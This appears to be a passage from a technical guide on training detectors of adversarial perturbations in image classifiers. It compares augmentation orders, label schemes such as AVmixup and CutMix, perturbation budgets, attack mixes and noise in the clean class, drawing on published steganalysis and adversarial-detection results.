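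Transforming images before attacking them takes more computation. In a training run the size of the ImageNet experiment by Metzen and colleagues, with 10,000 images and 500 epochs, attacking each image once with ten-step PGD would take 100,000 forward-backward passes through the target classifier, one for each step on each image. Attacking a newly transformed version of each image in every epoch would take 50 million. Attacking each image once and rechecking the success labels in every epoch would take 100,000 forward-backward passes plus 5 million forward passes. A compromise is to prepare eight transformed versions of each image in advance and attack each version once, which would take 800,000 forward-backward passes.

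The closest thing to a direct test of the two orders comes from steganalysis, the detection of messages hidden in images. A hidden message, like a perturbation, changes the pixels only slightly, so researchers in that field also have to vary their training images without destroying the signal. In *CIS-Net* (2019), the researchers rotated 5,000 training photographs by 90, 180 and 270 degrees before hiding messages in the resulting 20,000 images. They report lower error rates than without the rotated copies.

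Lorch and Böhme (2024), in *Landscape More Secure Than Portrait?*, tried both orders with JPEG photographs of 512 by 512 pixels and three methods of hiding messages. These are the accuracies for J-UNIWARD, the method that was hardest to detect:

| Training images | Test images in original orientation | Test images rotated by 90° |
|---|---|---|
| No rotation | 88.4% | 80.1% |
| Hide the message, then rotate | 89.7% | 89.7% |
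| Rotate, then compress and hide the message | 91.1% | 78.0% |

Rotating first gave the best results on ordinary test images for all three methods, by 0.1 to 1.4 percentage points, but those detectors lost 5 to 13 points when the test images were rotated. Lorch and Böhme traced most of this to JPEG compression. JPEG rounds off patterns using a table of step sizes, and most tables use different steps for horizontal and vertical patterns. Rotating a photograph before compression leaves the compression marks in their usual orientation, but rotating it afterwards turns the marks too. A detector trained only on marks in the usual orientation therefore does well on ordinary images but badly when the marks are rotated.

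Perturbation detectors differ in that their training photographs have usually already been JPEG-compressed, so rotating a photograph also rotates its compression marks, whether the attack comes before or after the rotation. But the result suggests that transforming images before the attack suits a detector whose inputs will look like its training images, and does not make it robust to images that were processed differently.

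A transformation can also harm training even when the perturbation is added after it. Yedroudj, Chaumont and Comby (2018), in *How to augment a small learning set*, started with 4,000 pairs of clean and message-carrying photographs and added altered versions. Their description suggests that they hid the messages after altering the clean photographs, which would have left the messages intact. Shifting the photographs by half a pixel, which requires interpolation, nevertheless raised the detector's error from 27.8% to 34.7% for one hiding method and from 36.7% to 47.8% for another, where guessing gives 50%. Enlarging the photographs to twice their width and height and shrinking them again raised the errors to 31.2% and 42.6%. The likely cause is that interpolation smoothed the added photographs, while the test photographs had not been smoothed.

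Cropping could do similar harm, even though it involves no interpolation. When Yedroudj and colleagues added 256-pixel crops from the full-resolution originals, the errors rose to 34.8% and 44.2%. A small crop from a large photograph is mostly smooth surface, with far fewer edges than a whole photograph shrunk to 256 pixels. Adding versions shrunk to the usual size with a different interpolation method changed the errors much less, from a fall of 2.2 points to a rise of 0.8.

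When training a perturbation detector, it makes sense to resize each photograph once, as the deployed system does, and attack it at that size. Random rescaling trains the detector on clean images that it may never receive, even when every perturbation in the training set is new.

### Processing both classes identically

Whichever order the engineer chooses, the clean and attacked copies must go through the same steps. Otherwise the detector can score well by recognising a trace of resizing or compression that only one class has. A safe version of the transform-first pipeline looks like this:

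1. Decode the photograph and resize it with the deployed system's own code.
2. Apply the random flip, crop or other change, round every pixel to a whole grey level, and keep the result as the clean copy.
3. Attack that clean copy and round the result in the same way.
4. Save both copies in the same lossless format. If the experiment calls for JPEG, compress both with the same program and settings.

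Rounding is easy to overlook because attack software usually works with fractional pixel values. The PGD attacks in *Reverse engineering adversarial attacks with fingerprints from adversarial examples* used 250 steps of size 2.5ε/250. With ε at 8 grey levels, each step is 0.08 of a grey level, so most attacked pixels will end up between whole values unless they are rounded. If the clean pixels are all whole numbers, a detector could separate the classes by detecting fractional values, and would then fail on attacked images saved as ordinary 8-bit files. The engineer should also check the success label after rounding, because the detector trains on the rounded image.

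Steganalysts also match the random choices. In *BitMix*, Yu, Ahn and colleagues (2020) gave each clean image and its message-carrying copy the same random rotation and flip, and put both in the same training batch. The two images then differ only in the hidden signal, so only that signal helps the detector tell them apart. The same arrangement works for a perturbation detector and requires no extra computation.

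Processing both classes equally removes differences between them, but the training images can still be unsuitable. Yedroudj and colleagues started with uncompressed originals and added photographs from a large web collection, which were all decompressed JPEGs from unknown cameras. Both classes came from the same sources, but adding about 10,000 pairs still raised the error for the easier hiding method from 27.8% to 34.2%, and adding a million raised it to 44.6%.

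### Transformations that copy pixels

Some transformations only move pixels, discard them or replace them with a constant, so every remaining pixel keeps the exact value the attacker gave it. The table describes the effects of applying these transformations after the attack to an image of 224 by 224 pixels (50,176 in total).

| Transformation | Values of remaining pixels | Original area kept | Presence label | Success label |
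|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal flip | Unchanged | 100% | Correct | Often still correct, but needs a check |
| Quarter-turn | Unchanged | 100% | Correct | Unreliable, because the classifier may also misread the clean copy |
| Shift by 8 pixels along one axis | Unchanged | 96.4% | Correct if δ covers the image | Can change after a shift of one pixel |
| 200-pixel crop, no resizing | Unchanged | 79.7% | Correct if δ covers the image | Needs a check, at a size that the classifier accepts |
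| Pad by 12 pixels, crop back to 224 | Unchanged | 89.6% to 100% | Correct if δ covers the image | As for a shift |
| 56-pixel cutout | Unchanged outside the square | 93.75% | Correct if δ extends beyond the square | Needs a check, because the square may hide the object |
| CutMix with a 112-pixel square | Unchanged, but from two images | 75% of one, 25% of the other | 1 if either part contains a perturbation | Unclear, because the image may show two objects |

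Steganalysts have relied mainly on flips and quarter-turns, which together give eight versions of each square image, including the original. Yu and colleagues explain that blurring, shearing or adding noise changes an image more than the hidden message does, so a network trained on the results labelled "contains a message" learns the wrong thing. In Yedroudj and colleagues' experiments, flips and rotations alone cut the two error rates from 27.8% to 24.2% and from 36.6% to 34.8%. Adding 10,000 new photographs from similar cameras instead gave almost the same improvement, to 23.7% and 34.4%, and doing both reduced the errors to 20.8% and 31.1%.

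Hidden messages are an imperfect analogy for adversarial perturbations. In one example from Yu and colleagues, the hidden message altered 5,202 of 65,536 pixels, or 8%, whereas FGSM changes almost every pixel, often by several grey levels. A perturbation is therefore probably harder to erase. It also depends on a target classifier, unlike a hidden message.

#### Flips and quarter-turns

A horizontal flip preserves every pixel value and every difference between neighbouring pixels, so a detector that reads pixels still has all the evidence. The mirrored pattern may look slightly unusual, because the target classifier's filters aren't symmetrical and an attacker starting from the mirrored photograph would have computed a somewhat different δ.

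A flip can have a larger effect on a feature-reading detector. FGSM shifts a unit's weighted sum effectively because each change to the input has the same sign as its weight. After a flip, each change is multiplied by the weight at the mirrored position instead. If the signs of those weights are unrelated to the changes, the contributions mostly cancel, and their total is typically smaller by a factor of about √n, where n is the number of input values. For a 224 by 224 colour image, that factor is 388.

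Real classifiers are much less sensitive than this single unit, because they usually train on flipped photographs and learn filters for both directions. In *RAID*, a random horizontal flip changed the success rate of attacks on detectors of AI-generated images by at most 7.9 percentage points, at a budget of 16/255. If only half the images were flipped, as is common with random flips, the effect on those images would be up to twice as large. A random crop to 64 by 64 pixels had a much larger effect, leaving success rates of 7.7% to 43.7%, but it also removed most of each picture.

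Some detectors use changes in a classifier's activations. *AEGIS* (2026) describes one that makes ten altered copies of each image, using flips, small geometric distortions, brightness changes, motion blur, cutout and JPEG compression. A fixed network processes the copies, and the detector uses five measures of how much the network's predictions and its early and middle-layer features vary. *AEGIS* calls these alterations label-preserving, and most of them do preserve a label for whether a perturbation is present, but the method depends on the features changing. An engineer who wants flipped examples for training a feature-reading detector should therefore flip each image before attacking it, so that the activations show the effect of an attack on the flipped image. *GraphRectify* computes its PGD examples against the frozen classifier during detector training. It also flips and shifts a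 copy of the clean image for the parts of its loss that compare images with one another.

Quarter-turns require more caution than flips. Lorch and Böhme found that rotating test images by 90 degrees raised one message detector's false-positive rate from 8% to 37% and reduced the accuracy of a detector of AI-generated images from 100% to 67%. Training on rotated images fixed the problem for message detectors, so quarter-turns are worth including if the deployed system will receive both portrait and landscape photographs that someone has rotated. If it will receive only upright photographs, quarter-turns add clean training images of a kind it will never encounter in use.

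#### Shifts, crops and padding

In a 224-pixel image, a 200-pixel crop can start at any of 25 positions along each axis, which gives 625 crops. Each keeps 40,000 of the 50,176 pixels. The signal-to-noise ratio of an evenly spread δ is proportional to the square root of the area, so the crop keeps 89% of that ratio and the 56-pixel cutout keeps 97%.

The detector has to accept the smaller image without resizing it. A convolutional network that averages its features over all positions before the final layer can do this, and can process full 224-pixel images once deployed. A network with a fixed input size can train on 200-pixel crops and, when deployed, average its output over several crops of each image.

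Shifting an image relative to JPEG's 8-by-8 blocks changes its compression errors, which affects a detector that uses a JPEG residual. The engineer can avoid this by computing the residual from the full image before cropping it, or by starting crops only at multiples of eight pixels, which leaves 16 of the 625 positions. If the deployed detector will receive images with arbitrary alignment, the engineer should use all 625 positions so that the detector learns to handle them.

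Crop-and-pad keeps the image size constant, usually by adding a border and taking a random crop of the original size. This shifts the image by whole pixels and fills in the exposed edges. With a 12-pixel border, a 224-pixel image keeps 94.5% of its area on average. The four-pixel padding in *GraphRectify* removes up to 23% of a 32-pixel CIFAR-10 image, because a shift of the same number of pixels changes a small image much more than a large one.

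Padding and cutout are exceptions to the advice to transform first. If an engineer adds a black border and then attacks the whole image, the border is exactly zero in the clean copy, but many of its pixels are above zero in the attacked copy. The detector can then tell the copies apart by the border alone, much as a detector of attacked MNIST digits can check whether the background is black. A cutout square creates the same cue in the middle of the image. Attacking first avoids this because both copies then receive identical blank areas, and the remaining pixels in the attacked copy keep the attacker's values. If a feature-reading detector needs a fresh attack on the padded image, the engineer can restrict the attack to pixels outside the blank areas.

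#### CutMix

CutMix pastes a rectangle from one training image into another and mixes their labels in proportion to area. For an ordinary classifier, an image that is three-quarters cat and one-quarter dog gets a label of 0.75 for cat and 0.25 for dog.

This rule conflicts with the meaning of a presence label. If an engineer pastes a 112-pixel square from an attacked image into a clean one, CutMix assigns the label 0.25, but the image contains a perturbation, so its presence label is 1. A detector trained to output 0.25 for such an image would miss it at a threshold of 0.5. When a signal is spread unevenly, a rectangle's area is also a poor measure of how much of the signal it contains. Yu and colleagues show two rectangles in one photograph that each cover 25% of the area but contain 12% and 27% of the pixels that the message altered.

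CutMix with area labels still helped slightly overall in their tests, cutting the error of one message detector from 11.60% to 11.43% and of another from 16.00% to 15.06%, although the first detector's AUC fell very slightly. For presence labels, it is simpler to paste only between two clean images or between two attacked ones. Both classes then contain the same kind of seam, and every label stays at 0 or 1. Pasting between a clean image and its own attacked copy leaves the scene intact but requires a different labelling rule.

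### Evidence from a denoiser

*Reverse Engineering of Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations* (2022) has the most detailed comparison of these transformations on adversarial images. Gong, Yao and colleagues, a different group from the Gong, Wang and Ku who built the 2017 pixel-reading detector, trained a denoiser, a network that takes an attacked image and estimates the clean one. Subtracting its output from the attacked image gives an estimate of δ. Like a pixel-reading detector, the denoiser needs augmentation to preserve fine detail.

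Gong and colleagues ruled out blurring and colour changes because these would interfere with recovering the original pair of images. They then compared rotation, translation, crop-and-pad, cutout and CutMix with training on unaltered images. CutMix and crop-and-pad improved both measures, pixel error and agreement with the classifier's original predictions. Combining these two transformations helped further, so the final method uses both.

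That method also changed the loss, which makes its headline results a poor guide to what augmentation contributed. The original loss is the average absolute difference between the recovered image and the true clean image. Gong and colleagues added a second term, which penalises the denoiser when a classifier's predictions change. One part of it compares the recovered clean image with the true one. The other adds the estimated perturbation to the true clean image and compares the result with the real attacked image. Their ablation experiments, in which they removed one component at a time, make it possible to separate the effects:

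| Training method | Pixel error (lower is better) | Same prediction as clean image | Same prediction as attacked image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original loss, no augmentation | 9.32 | 42.8% | 72.0% |
| Original loss, with augmentation | 8.92 | 47.6% | 73.4% |
| Both loss terms, augmentation in the pixel term only | 13.50 | 84.0% | 80.0% |
| Both loss terms, all augmentations in both | 15.52 | 83.6% | 75.9% |
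| Both loss terms, filtered augmentation in the prediction term | 13.04 | 85.7% | 80.4% |

The first two rows show the effect of augmentation alone. It modestly improved all three measures, raising agreement on clean images by 4.8 percentage points. The full method's gain of 42.9 points came mostly from the new loss term. The results appear to come from single training runs, so the smaller differences may be partly due to chance.

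Training a denoiser also avoids the labelling problem with CutMix. Gong and colleagues could apply the same cut and paste to the attacked and clean versions of the images, then use the clean composite as the target for the attacked one, whereas a detector has to reduce the composite to a single label. Their success with CutMix is therefore stronger evidence that cutting and pasting preserves useful pixel detail than that a detector should train on labels mixed in proportion to area. As a preliminary test, they built a detector from the finished denoiser by checking whether denoising changed which parts of the image the classifier relied on. It outperformed a detector built from an older denoiser, but the two denoisers differed in their losses as well as their augmentation, so augmentation may not explain the improvement.

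#### Is linearity the right test?

Gong and colleagues chose spatial transformations because these preserve the perturbation "in a linear way". In symbols,

t(x + δ) = t(x) + t(δ)

All the copying transformations in the earlier table satisfy this equation, if any filled areas are black and CutMix pastes the matching patch into each member of a pair. Resizing also satisfies it, but can erase a checkerboard perturbation completely. Gaussian blur satisfies it because each blurred pixel is a weighted average of its neighbours, but Gong and colleagues rejected blur. Brightening an image by a constant is not strictly linear, but it leaves δ almost intact.

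The transformed perturbation t(δ) should still contain the information in δ. A flip preserves all of it, while a crop preserves only the part inside the window, which it leaves unchanged. Shrinking by averaging permanently destroys some of the information. Even a mathematically reversible transformation can make parts of the perturbation so faint that rounding erases them. Requiring a transformation to copy pixels is stricter than requiring it to preserve information, and rules out some enlargements that would lose little. It is still a useful default because it is easy to check and keeps the perturbation at the scale it will have when the detector is used.

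#### Filtering by the classifier's decisions

The last row of the table reflects a filter that Gong and colleagues applied to the second loss term. With F for the class that a classifier chooses, they kept a transformation for a given pair of images only if

F(t(x)) = F(x) and F(t(x + δ)) = F(x + δ)

The first condition rejects crops that spoil the clean image, for example by removing the object. The second rejects changes that alter what the attack achieves. Using every transformation without the filter lowered agreement on attacked images to 75.9%, from 80.0% with no augmentation in that term. With the filter, agreement was only 0.4 points higher than with no augmentation.

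For a detector with success labels, a similar check is worth the two extra forward passes per pair. It should use the actual target classifier. Gong and colleagues used VGG19 for all their images, though they had attacked five networks. Their rule is also stricter than a success label requires, because it rejects an attacked image that moves from one wrong class to another. The engineer could instead drop the pair if the classifier misclassifies t(x), and otherwise assign label 1 only if it misclassifies t(x + δ).

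With presence labels, the filter would throw away valid examples, including almost all the DeepFool images in the one-pixel shift test by Xie and colleagues. The detector would then be trained mainly on attacks strong enough to still work after the image is shifted.

### Visible patches

Attackers can also use an adversarial patch, a conspicuous printed or pasted shape that misleads a classifier. A patch changes only one area of the image, but drastically, and attackers usually design it to work at different positions and angles. Resizing and colour changes are much less likely to erase it.

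Kumar and Agarwal (2026), in *The Unseen Adversaries*, tested augmentation on a patch detector. They used a vision transformer, a type of image network, to extract features, and trained a simple classifier to separate clean images from patched ones. They trained the detector on one patch design and tested it on nine others, with and without added image noise. One of the augmentation methods they tried was RandAugment, which applies randomly chosen changes from a standard list.

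| Training method | Accuracy on new patches | Accuracy on new patches with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Agarwal's own method | 85% | 80% |
| RandAugment | 86% | 78% |
| Cutout | 83% | 81% |
| Strong colour and geometric changes | 86% | 81% |

The paper's table gives these results as fractions, such as 0.86, but its text prints them as "0.86%", which must mean 86%. No method differs from the paper's own method by more than two points in either column. When the detector trained on the most useful patch design, accuracy had a standard deviation of 6 to 8 points across the nine new designs, so the ranking is weak evidence for or against any of these augmentations. The results suggest that a patch detector can tolerate strong colour and geometric changes, but they provide little evidence about whether a detector of faint perturbations can.

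Kumar and Agarwal also trained with random noise. They report that accuracy fell from 85.26% to 79.81% and conclude that noise in training does not help. But after rounding, these two figures match their own method's results on test images without and with noise. The fall may therefore come from adding noise to the test images, and if so, it is not evidence about the effect of noise in training.

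Crops and cutouts can remove an adversarial patch and make its label wrong, which rarely happens with perturbations spread over the whole image. Suppose a 50-pixel square patch sits in the corner of a 224-pixel image. A 200-pixel crop removes at most 24 rows and 24 columns, so at least 27% of the patch remains. A random 112-pixel crop misses the patch completely about four times in five. If the label stays at 1, the detector trains on thousands of ordinary pictures labelled as attacks. Cutout is less risky because a randomly placed 56-pixel square completely covers a 50-pixel patch in the middle of the image only about once in 580 times.

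The solution is to save a mask of the patch's pixels and apply every geometric change to both the image and the mask. If no marked pixels remain, the image is clean and its presence label becomes 0. If only a sliver remains, the presence label is still 1, but the engineer may prefer to drop the example rather than train the detector to recognise a few coloured pixels. Success labels require rerunning the classifier in either case, because part of a patch may or may not still work.

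Attacks such as JSMA alter a small number of scattered pixels, so a crop that keeps 80% of the image's area may keep nearly all of the perturbation or almost none of it. The engineer has both x and x + δ, and can easily measure the fraction kept by summing δ² inside the crop and dividing by the sum over the whole image.

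## Varying the perturbation instead of the picture

An engineer can also leave the photograph alone and vary δ. The same photograph can be combined with stronger or weaker versions of one perturbation, perturbations from several attacks, or an artificial pattern that no attack produced. This involves no cropping or interpolation, so the fine pattern stays intact and the photograph looks as it will when the detector is in use. Choosing labels becomes harder, because someone has to decide what the detector should output for a very faint perturbation, or for random noise as large as an attack's perturbation.

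### Adversarial vertex mixup

Mixup, an augmentation for ordinary classifiers, blends two training images and blends their labels in the same proportion. *How Does Mixup Help With Robustness and Generalization?* (2020) explains mathematically why this reduces overfitting and makes a classifier more resistant to single-step attacks. Ordinary mixup suits a detector badly because blending an attacked photograph with an unrelated clean one weakens δ and lays one picture over another, producing an image the deployed system will never receive.

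In *Adversarial Vertex Mixup*, Lee, Lee and Yoon (2020) blended each image with an attacked version of itself to train classifiers to resist attacks. They argued that training for resistance can overfit to the features of the attacked images, and used soft labels (values between 0 and 1) to counter this.

Hwang, Lee and Rhee (2021), in *AID-Purifier*, used the method, often shortened to AVmixup, to train a network that separates clean images from attacked ones. The network is a feature-reading detector. It takes activations from two layers of a frozen classifier, averages them over all positions in the image and passes the averages through a few fully connected layers. Each training step works as follows:

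1. Attack a clean image x with PGD to get a perturbation δ.
2. Extend the perturbation by a factor γ, which gives the "adversarial vertex" x + γδ.
3. Draw a random number u between 0 and 1.
4. Blend the two images: x̂ = u·x + (1 − u)·(x + γδ).
5. Blend their labels, 0 for clean and 1 for the vertex: t̂ = u·0 + (1 − u)·1 = 1 − u.
6. Update the detector with binary cross-entropy, using x̂ as the input and t̂ as the label.

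The blend in step 4 simplifies to

x̂ = x + (1 − u)·γ·δ

so the photograph does not change at all, and only the strength of the perturbation varies. Take γ = 2, a δ of 8/255 and u = 0.75. The added perturbation is 0.25 × 2 × 8/255 = 4/255, and the label is 0.25. Other values of u give the following:

| u | Added perturbation | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 4/255 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 8/255 | 0.5 |
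| 0.25 | 12/255 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 16/255 | 1 |

Hwang and colleagues set γ to 2 for SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, and to 1.5 for CIFAR-10 and two other datasets. One PGD run therefore produces a continuous range of perturbation strengths, from near zero to well beyond the original budget.

### Should a weak perturbation get a weak label?

In the table above, the attack at its original strength of 8/255 gets a label of only 0.5. In general that label is 1/γ, so it would be 0.67 with γ = 1.5. A detector that fitted the table's labels perfectly and flagged everything above 0.5 would miss the 4/255 perturbation and score the original 8/255 attack exactly at the threshold.

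Blended labels make more sense for Hwang and colleagues' purifier, which changes an image in small steps to lower the detector's output and then passes the result to the classifier. The detector still has to indicate which further changes would help as the perturbation weakens. It gives little guidance if its output is almost exactly 1 for every perturbed image, however faint the perturbation, but it gives some at every step if its output falls steadily as δ weakens.

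Presence labels record whether an image has been perturbed, so even a perturbation of 4/255 has a label of 1. The blended label instead measures the perturbation's strength relative to an arbitrary maximum, much as CutMix labels measure area. It is not the probability that someone has altered the image. It also does not measure the attack's success, because the chance of fooling the classifier need not rise in proportion to the perturbation's size.

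The engineer could keep the blended labels and lower the threshold. If γδ is 16/255, a threshold of 0.125 corresponds to a perturbation of 2/255. This works only if clean images reliably score below 0.125, and the procedure gives the detector few clean images to learn this from. With u drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the largest change to any pixel is below half a grey level in only about 3% of the examples. Adding unaltered images with label 0 would be sensible.

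Blended labels also change how to read the training loss. Even with a perfect fit, the cross-entropy is 0.56 for an example labelled 0.25, and the average over all values of u is 0.5. A detector that always outputs 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, so the useful range is between 0.69 and 0.5. A loss that levels off near 0.5 therefore does not mean training has failed.

For a detector that has to raise an alarm, it is simpler to keep the varied strengths but return to labels of 0 and 1. Unaltered images get label 0, and blends in which δ exceeds some minimum, such as one grey level, get label 1. The engineer discards weaker blends because rounding can erase their perturbations. With a maximum of 16 grey levels, this discards about 6% of the blends.

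The published evidence does not settle which labels are better for detection. In Appendix K of their paper, Hwang and colleagues compared versions of their purifier on SVHN under a PGD attack, with a classifier that had itself trained on attacked images:

| Augmentation used to train the detector | Classifier's accuracy after purification |
|---|---|
| No purifier at all | 38.17% |
| None | 46.02% |
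| Extended perturbation only ("AV") | 47.73% |
| Mixup | 48.49% |
| AVmixup | 49.85% |

These figures measure classification after purification, not detection. A detector could indicate better changes to the purifier without separating clean from attacked images more accurately. AVmixup also contributed only 3.8 of the 11.7 points gained, and no version combined blended images with labels of 0 and 1.

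The classifier was also unusual, in that it labelled only 67.39% of clean SVHN images correctly. Purification raised this to 89.20%, even though clean images contain no perturbation to remove. On CIFAR-10, the complete purifier added only about one point for a classifier trained in the same way (from 51.64% to 52.65%), so any augmentation is unlikely to have made much difference there.

### Sampling budgets

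Training on perturbations of a single size can leave a detector unable to find smaller ones. Gong and colleagues' 2017 detector, which took image pixels as input, missed almost every perturbation a third as large as those in its training set. It still classified 99.96% of clean images correctly, so this accuracy did not reveal the failure. In their experiments, the detection rate was always close to either 100% or 0%.

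Gong and colleagues suggested that perturbations made with a small budget form a superset of those made with a larger one. If so, training at the smallest budget of interest would be enough. In *Detecting Adversarial Faces Using Only Real Face Self-Perturbations*, Wang, Xian and colleagues (2023) trained a separate detector at each of several budgets, using FGSM on photographs of faces. The table shows the percentage of attacked faces that each detector caught, with budgets in grey levels.

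| Training budget | Tested at 10 | Tested at 5 | Tested at 3 | Tested at 2 | Tested at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 66.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 5 | 100 | 99.7 | 54.3 | 9.2 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 99.8 | 100 | 95.2 | 86.8 | 26.6 |
| 2 | 99.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 54.1 | 62.0 | 52.5 | 52.9 |

Training on fainter perturbations, down to 3 grey levels, made the detector more sensitive and barely reduced its detection of strong ones. Training at 2 grey levels failed. The resulting detector missed every attack at that budget, although the one trained at 3 caught 86.8% of the same images. Metzen and colleagues had a similar failure in 2017 with a detector trained at their smallest L2 budget, and in both cases the images contained evidence of the attack that the detector did not learn to use.

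One compromise is to draw a new perturbation budget for every image. The detector can then learn easily from strong perturbations while staying sensitive to weak ones. This is an inference from experiments that each used a single budget, so an engineer should check the detection rate at each budget separately. If a detector fails to train on faint perturbations alone, starting with large budgets and adding smaller ones later may also help.

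The distribution of the budgets also matters. If the engineer draws them uniformly between 1 and 8 grey levels, only 14% of the examples fall below 2. Drawing the logarithm of the budget uniformly instead puts a third of the examples between 1 and 2, a third between 2 and 4, and a third between 4 and 8. The detector then gets more training examples with the small perturbations that detectors tend to miss.

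Running the attack at the chosen budget is more realistic than scaling a finished perturbation, which is what AVmixup does. For FGSM the two give the same result before rounding, because the perturbation is ε times the sign of the gradient. PGD takes a different path at each budget, so halving an 8/255 perturbation generally doesn't give the one PGD would produce at 4/255. If the engineer attacks each image only once, drawing the budget beforehand requires no extra computation. Scaling takes less computation when the detector needs many strengths of perturbation for the same image.

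### Sampling attacks

Adding an attack to the training set helps most when its perturbations differ from those already there. Wang and colleagues trained five simple face detectors, each on a different attack at 5/255, and tested them on all five attacks. The detector trained on PGD caught 99.4% of FGSM images and 99.7% of images from DIM, another gradient attack. It caught only 6.8% of images from TIM, which smooths the gradient and so tends to produce coarser perturbations, and none from Adv-Makeup, which uses an image generator to add make-up. A training set that already contains PGD would therefore gain little from DIM and more from TIM or Adv-Makeup.

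Transfer can also work in one direction only. On CIFAR-10, detectors that Metzen and colleagues trained on their iterative attack did well on FGSM, but those trained on FGSM did not do well on the iterative attack. They also found good transfer between the L∞ and L2 versions of the same attack, but not for the iterative attack on ImageNet, where a detector trained on the L2 version was 90% accurate on that version and 61% on the L∞ version. If an engineer can train on only a few attacks, a sensible first step is to build a small table of transfer between attacks and choose those that training on the others does not cover.

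Mixing FGSM and JSMA in training worked well for Gong and colleagues, but mixing attacks had the opposite effect on AID-Purifier. When its detector trained on PGD alone, the classifier labelled 37.25% of PGD-attacked SVHN images correctly after purification. Adding Carlini–Wagner examples to the training set reduced this to 8.51%, and adding DeepFool examples instead reduced it to 1.16%. (The paper's caption names an adversarially trained classifier, but the first result matches the one given elsewhere for an ordinary classifier.)

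The blended labels are one possible explanation. AVmixup sets each label relative to the attack's own δ, and DeepFool usually makes much smaller perturbations than PGD. A complete DeepFool perturbation can get a label of 0.5 while a larger PGD one, blended down to a quarter of its strength, gets 0.25 or less. The detector therefore receives contradictory examples of what "strong" means. Labels of 0 and 1 avoid this, as would a soft label based on the size of the change in grey levels. Purification may also have different requirements from detection, in which case the result is weak evidence about detectors.

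### Random noise in the clean class

A detector trained only on clean and attacked images can do well by flagging any fine-grained disturbance. It will then raise false alarms on photographs taken in poor light. Kalaria, Hazra and Chakrabarti (2021), in *Detecting Adversaries, yet Faltering to Noise?*, warn that many detection methods may confuse random noise with attacks.

Looking at a classifier's inner layers does not necessarily make it easier to tell adversarial perturbations from random noise. *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training* (2024) compared how far perturbations and noise of the same magnitude shifted the normalisation statistics (the averages and spreads of activations) of a ResNet-18 classifier. The two shifts were about equally large, although the perturbations reduced the classifier's accuracy far more. A detector that relied mainly on such statistics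 would probably flag both.

The direct remedy is to add random noise to some clean images and keep their label at 0. The detector can then no longer separate the classes by the amount of disturbance, and has to use the way an attack arranges its changes across the image. For this to work the noise has to match the perturbation closely. Kalaria and colleagues define their random perturbation as

x + U(−ε, ε)

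where U draws a value evenly between −ε and ε for each pixel value. This matches the attack's maximum but not its typical size. At ε = 8 grey levels, the noise has a root-mean-square size of about 4.6, while FGSM changes almost every value by the full 8. A detector could still tell them apart by strength alone.

Two other kinds of noise match adversarial perturbations more closely. For FGSM, the engineer can add either +ε or −ε at random to every pixel value, which produces noise of the same size as the attack's perturbation, except where values are clipped at black or white. For other attacks, shuffling the values of the perturbation δ among the pixels keeps the same set of changes but destroys their arrangement. Shuffling also removes any smoothness, so a detector might learn to recognise the coarser texture of the real attack. Mixing several kinds of noise, including some with the grain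 of the deployed camera, reduces that risk.

If only clean images receive added noise, the detector may learn to treat noise as a sign that an image is clean, and could then miss an attack on a noisy photograph. The engineer should therefore add noise to some images before attacking them and give the attacked copies label 1.

Kalaria and colleagues train their detector only on clean images, so they do not use this remedy. The detector reconstructs each image as an example of the class the target classifier predicts, and treats a poor match with the original as a sign of attack. Random noise seldom changes the prediction, so a noisy image of a cat is still reconstructed as a cat. If an attack makes the classifier predict "dog", the reconstruction matches the image poorly. Their work supports the diagnosis more than it supports putting noisy images in the clean class.

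Simulated variety may not cover everything that real inputs contain. *Shapes are not enough* (2026) describes a detector for attacks on particle-physics classifiers, trained entirely on simulated collisions. The detector accepted around 80% of clean events even at strict thresholds, but it flagged some unattacked real collisions. It also flagged many of the same clean events each time the researchers retrained it, which suggests something systematic in those events. An image detector trained only with artificial noise could have the same problem, so its clean class should also include real noisy photographs.

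### Perturbations made without an attack

Wang and colleagues went further and trained a face detector without any attacked images. They kept half of the real training faces as clean examples and altered the other half with artificial patterns, which they call self-perturbations. Nobody has to attack a face-recognition system, or even have access to one, to make them. The changes stay within 5 grey levels and follow one of these patterns:

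- In the point-wise pattern, every pixel changes by a random amount in a random direction.
- In the block-wise pattern, neighbouring pixels in small random areas change together.
- In the colour-patch pattern, small patches with gradual colour changes appear in detailed parts of the face, such as the eyes, nose and mouth. This imitates attacks that use image generators.

On LFW, a dataset of face pictures, the detector's AUC was at least 99.7% for each of eight gradient attacks, none of which it had trained on. On CelebA-HQ, a face dataset with more detailed and varied pictures, the AUC ranged from 91.7% to 99.7% for the same attacks, and was 96.6% and 89.7% for two attacks that use image generators.

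The complete system also has a regulariser and an output layer that detects local abnormalities, so these scores do not come from the self-perturbations alone. When Wang and colleagues kept those parts but trained on FGSM images instead, detection improved slightly for FGSM, to an AUC of 100%, but became much worse for other attacks. On CelebA-HQ, the AUC fell from 96.2% to 72.4% for TIM and from 96.6% to 52.1% (50% is guessing) for Adv-Makeup.

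They also trained a simpler detector on each pattern separately. These are its AUC scores on CelebA-HQ:

| Training pattern | FGSM | TIM | Adv-Makeup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point-wise | 99.6% | 64.5% | 50.8% |
| Block-wise | 81.4% | 98.9% | 76.5% |
| Colour patches | 65.5% | 70.7% | 85.5% |

Each pattern worked best on the attack with the most similar texture. Pixel-by-pixel noise was enough to train a detector for FGSM, and the coarser blocks were enough for TIM. Artificial perturbations should therefore vary in scale as well as strength. The results also mean that a detector can do well by recognising textures that ordinary photographs lack, without learning anything specific to attacks.

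This method conflicts with adding noise to the clean class. Its point-wise pattern is random noise labelled "attacked", and the same kind of noise cannot usefully have both labels in one training set. A detector trained this way would probably flag a noisy photograph that nobody had attacked. That may be acceptable at a passport desk with controlled lighting, where any unusual disturbance is worth checking. For a street camera at night, it would cause too many false alarms, so labelling noise as clean and combining it with real attacks is safer.

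Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a detector trained on LFW failed on attacked faces from CelebA-HQ, so it still depended on its training photographs even though it was trained without attacks. They also state that fewer than 1% of attacks succeeded at their budget of 5/255. Their scores therefore mostly measure whether the detector finds a perturbation, and give little evidence of whether it finds the ones that fool a face-recognition system.

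### Training against a changing attacker

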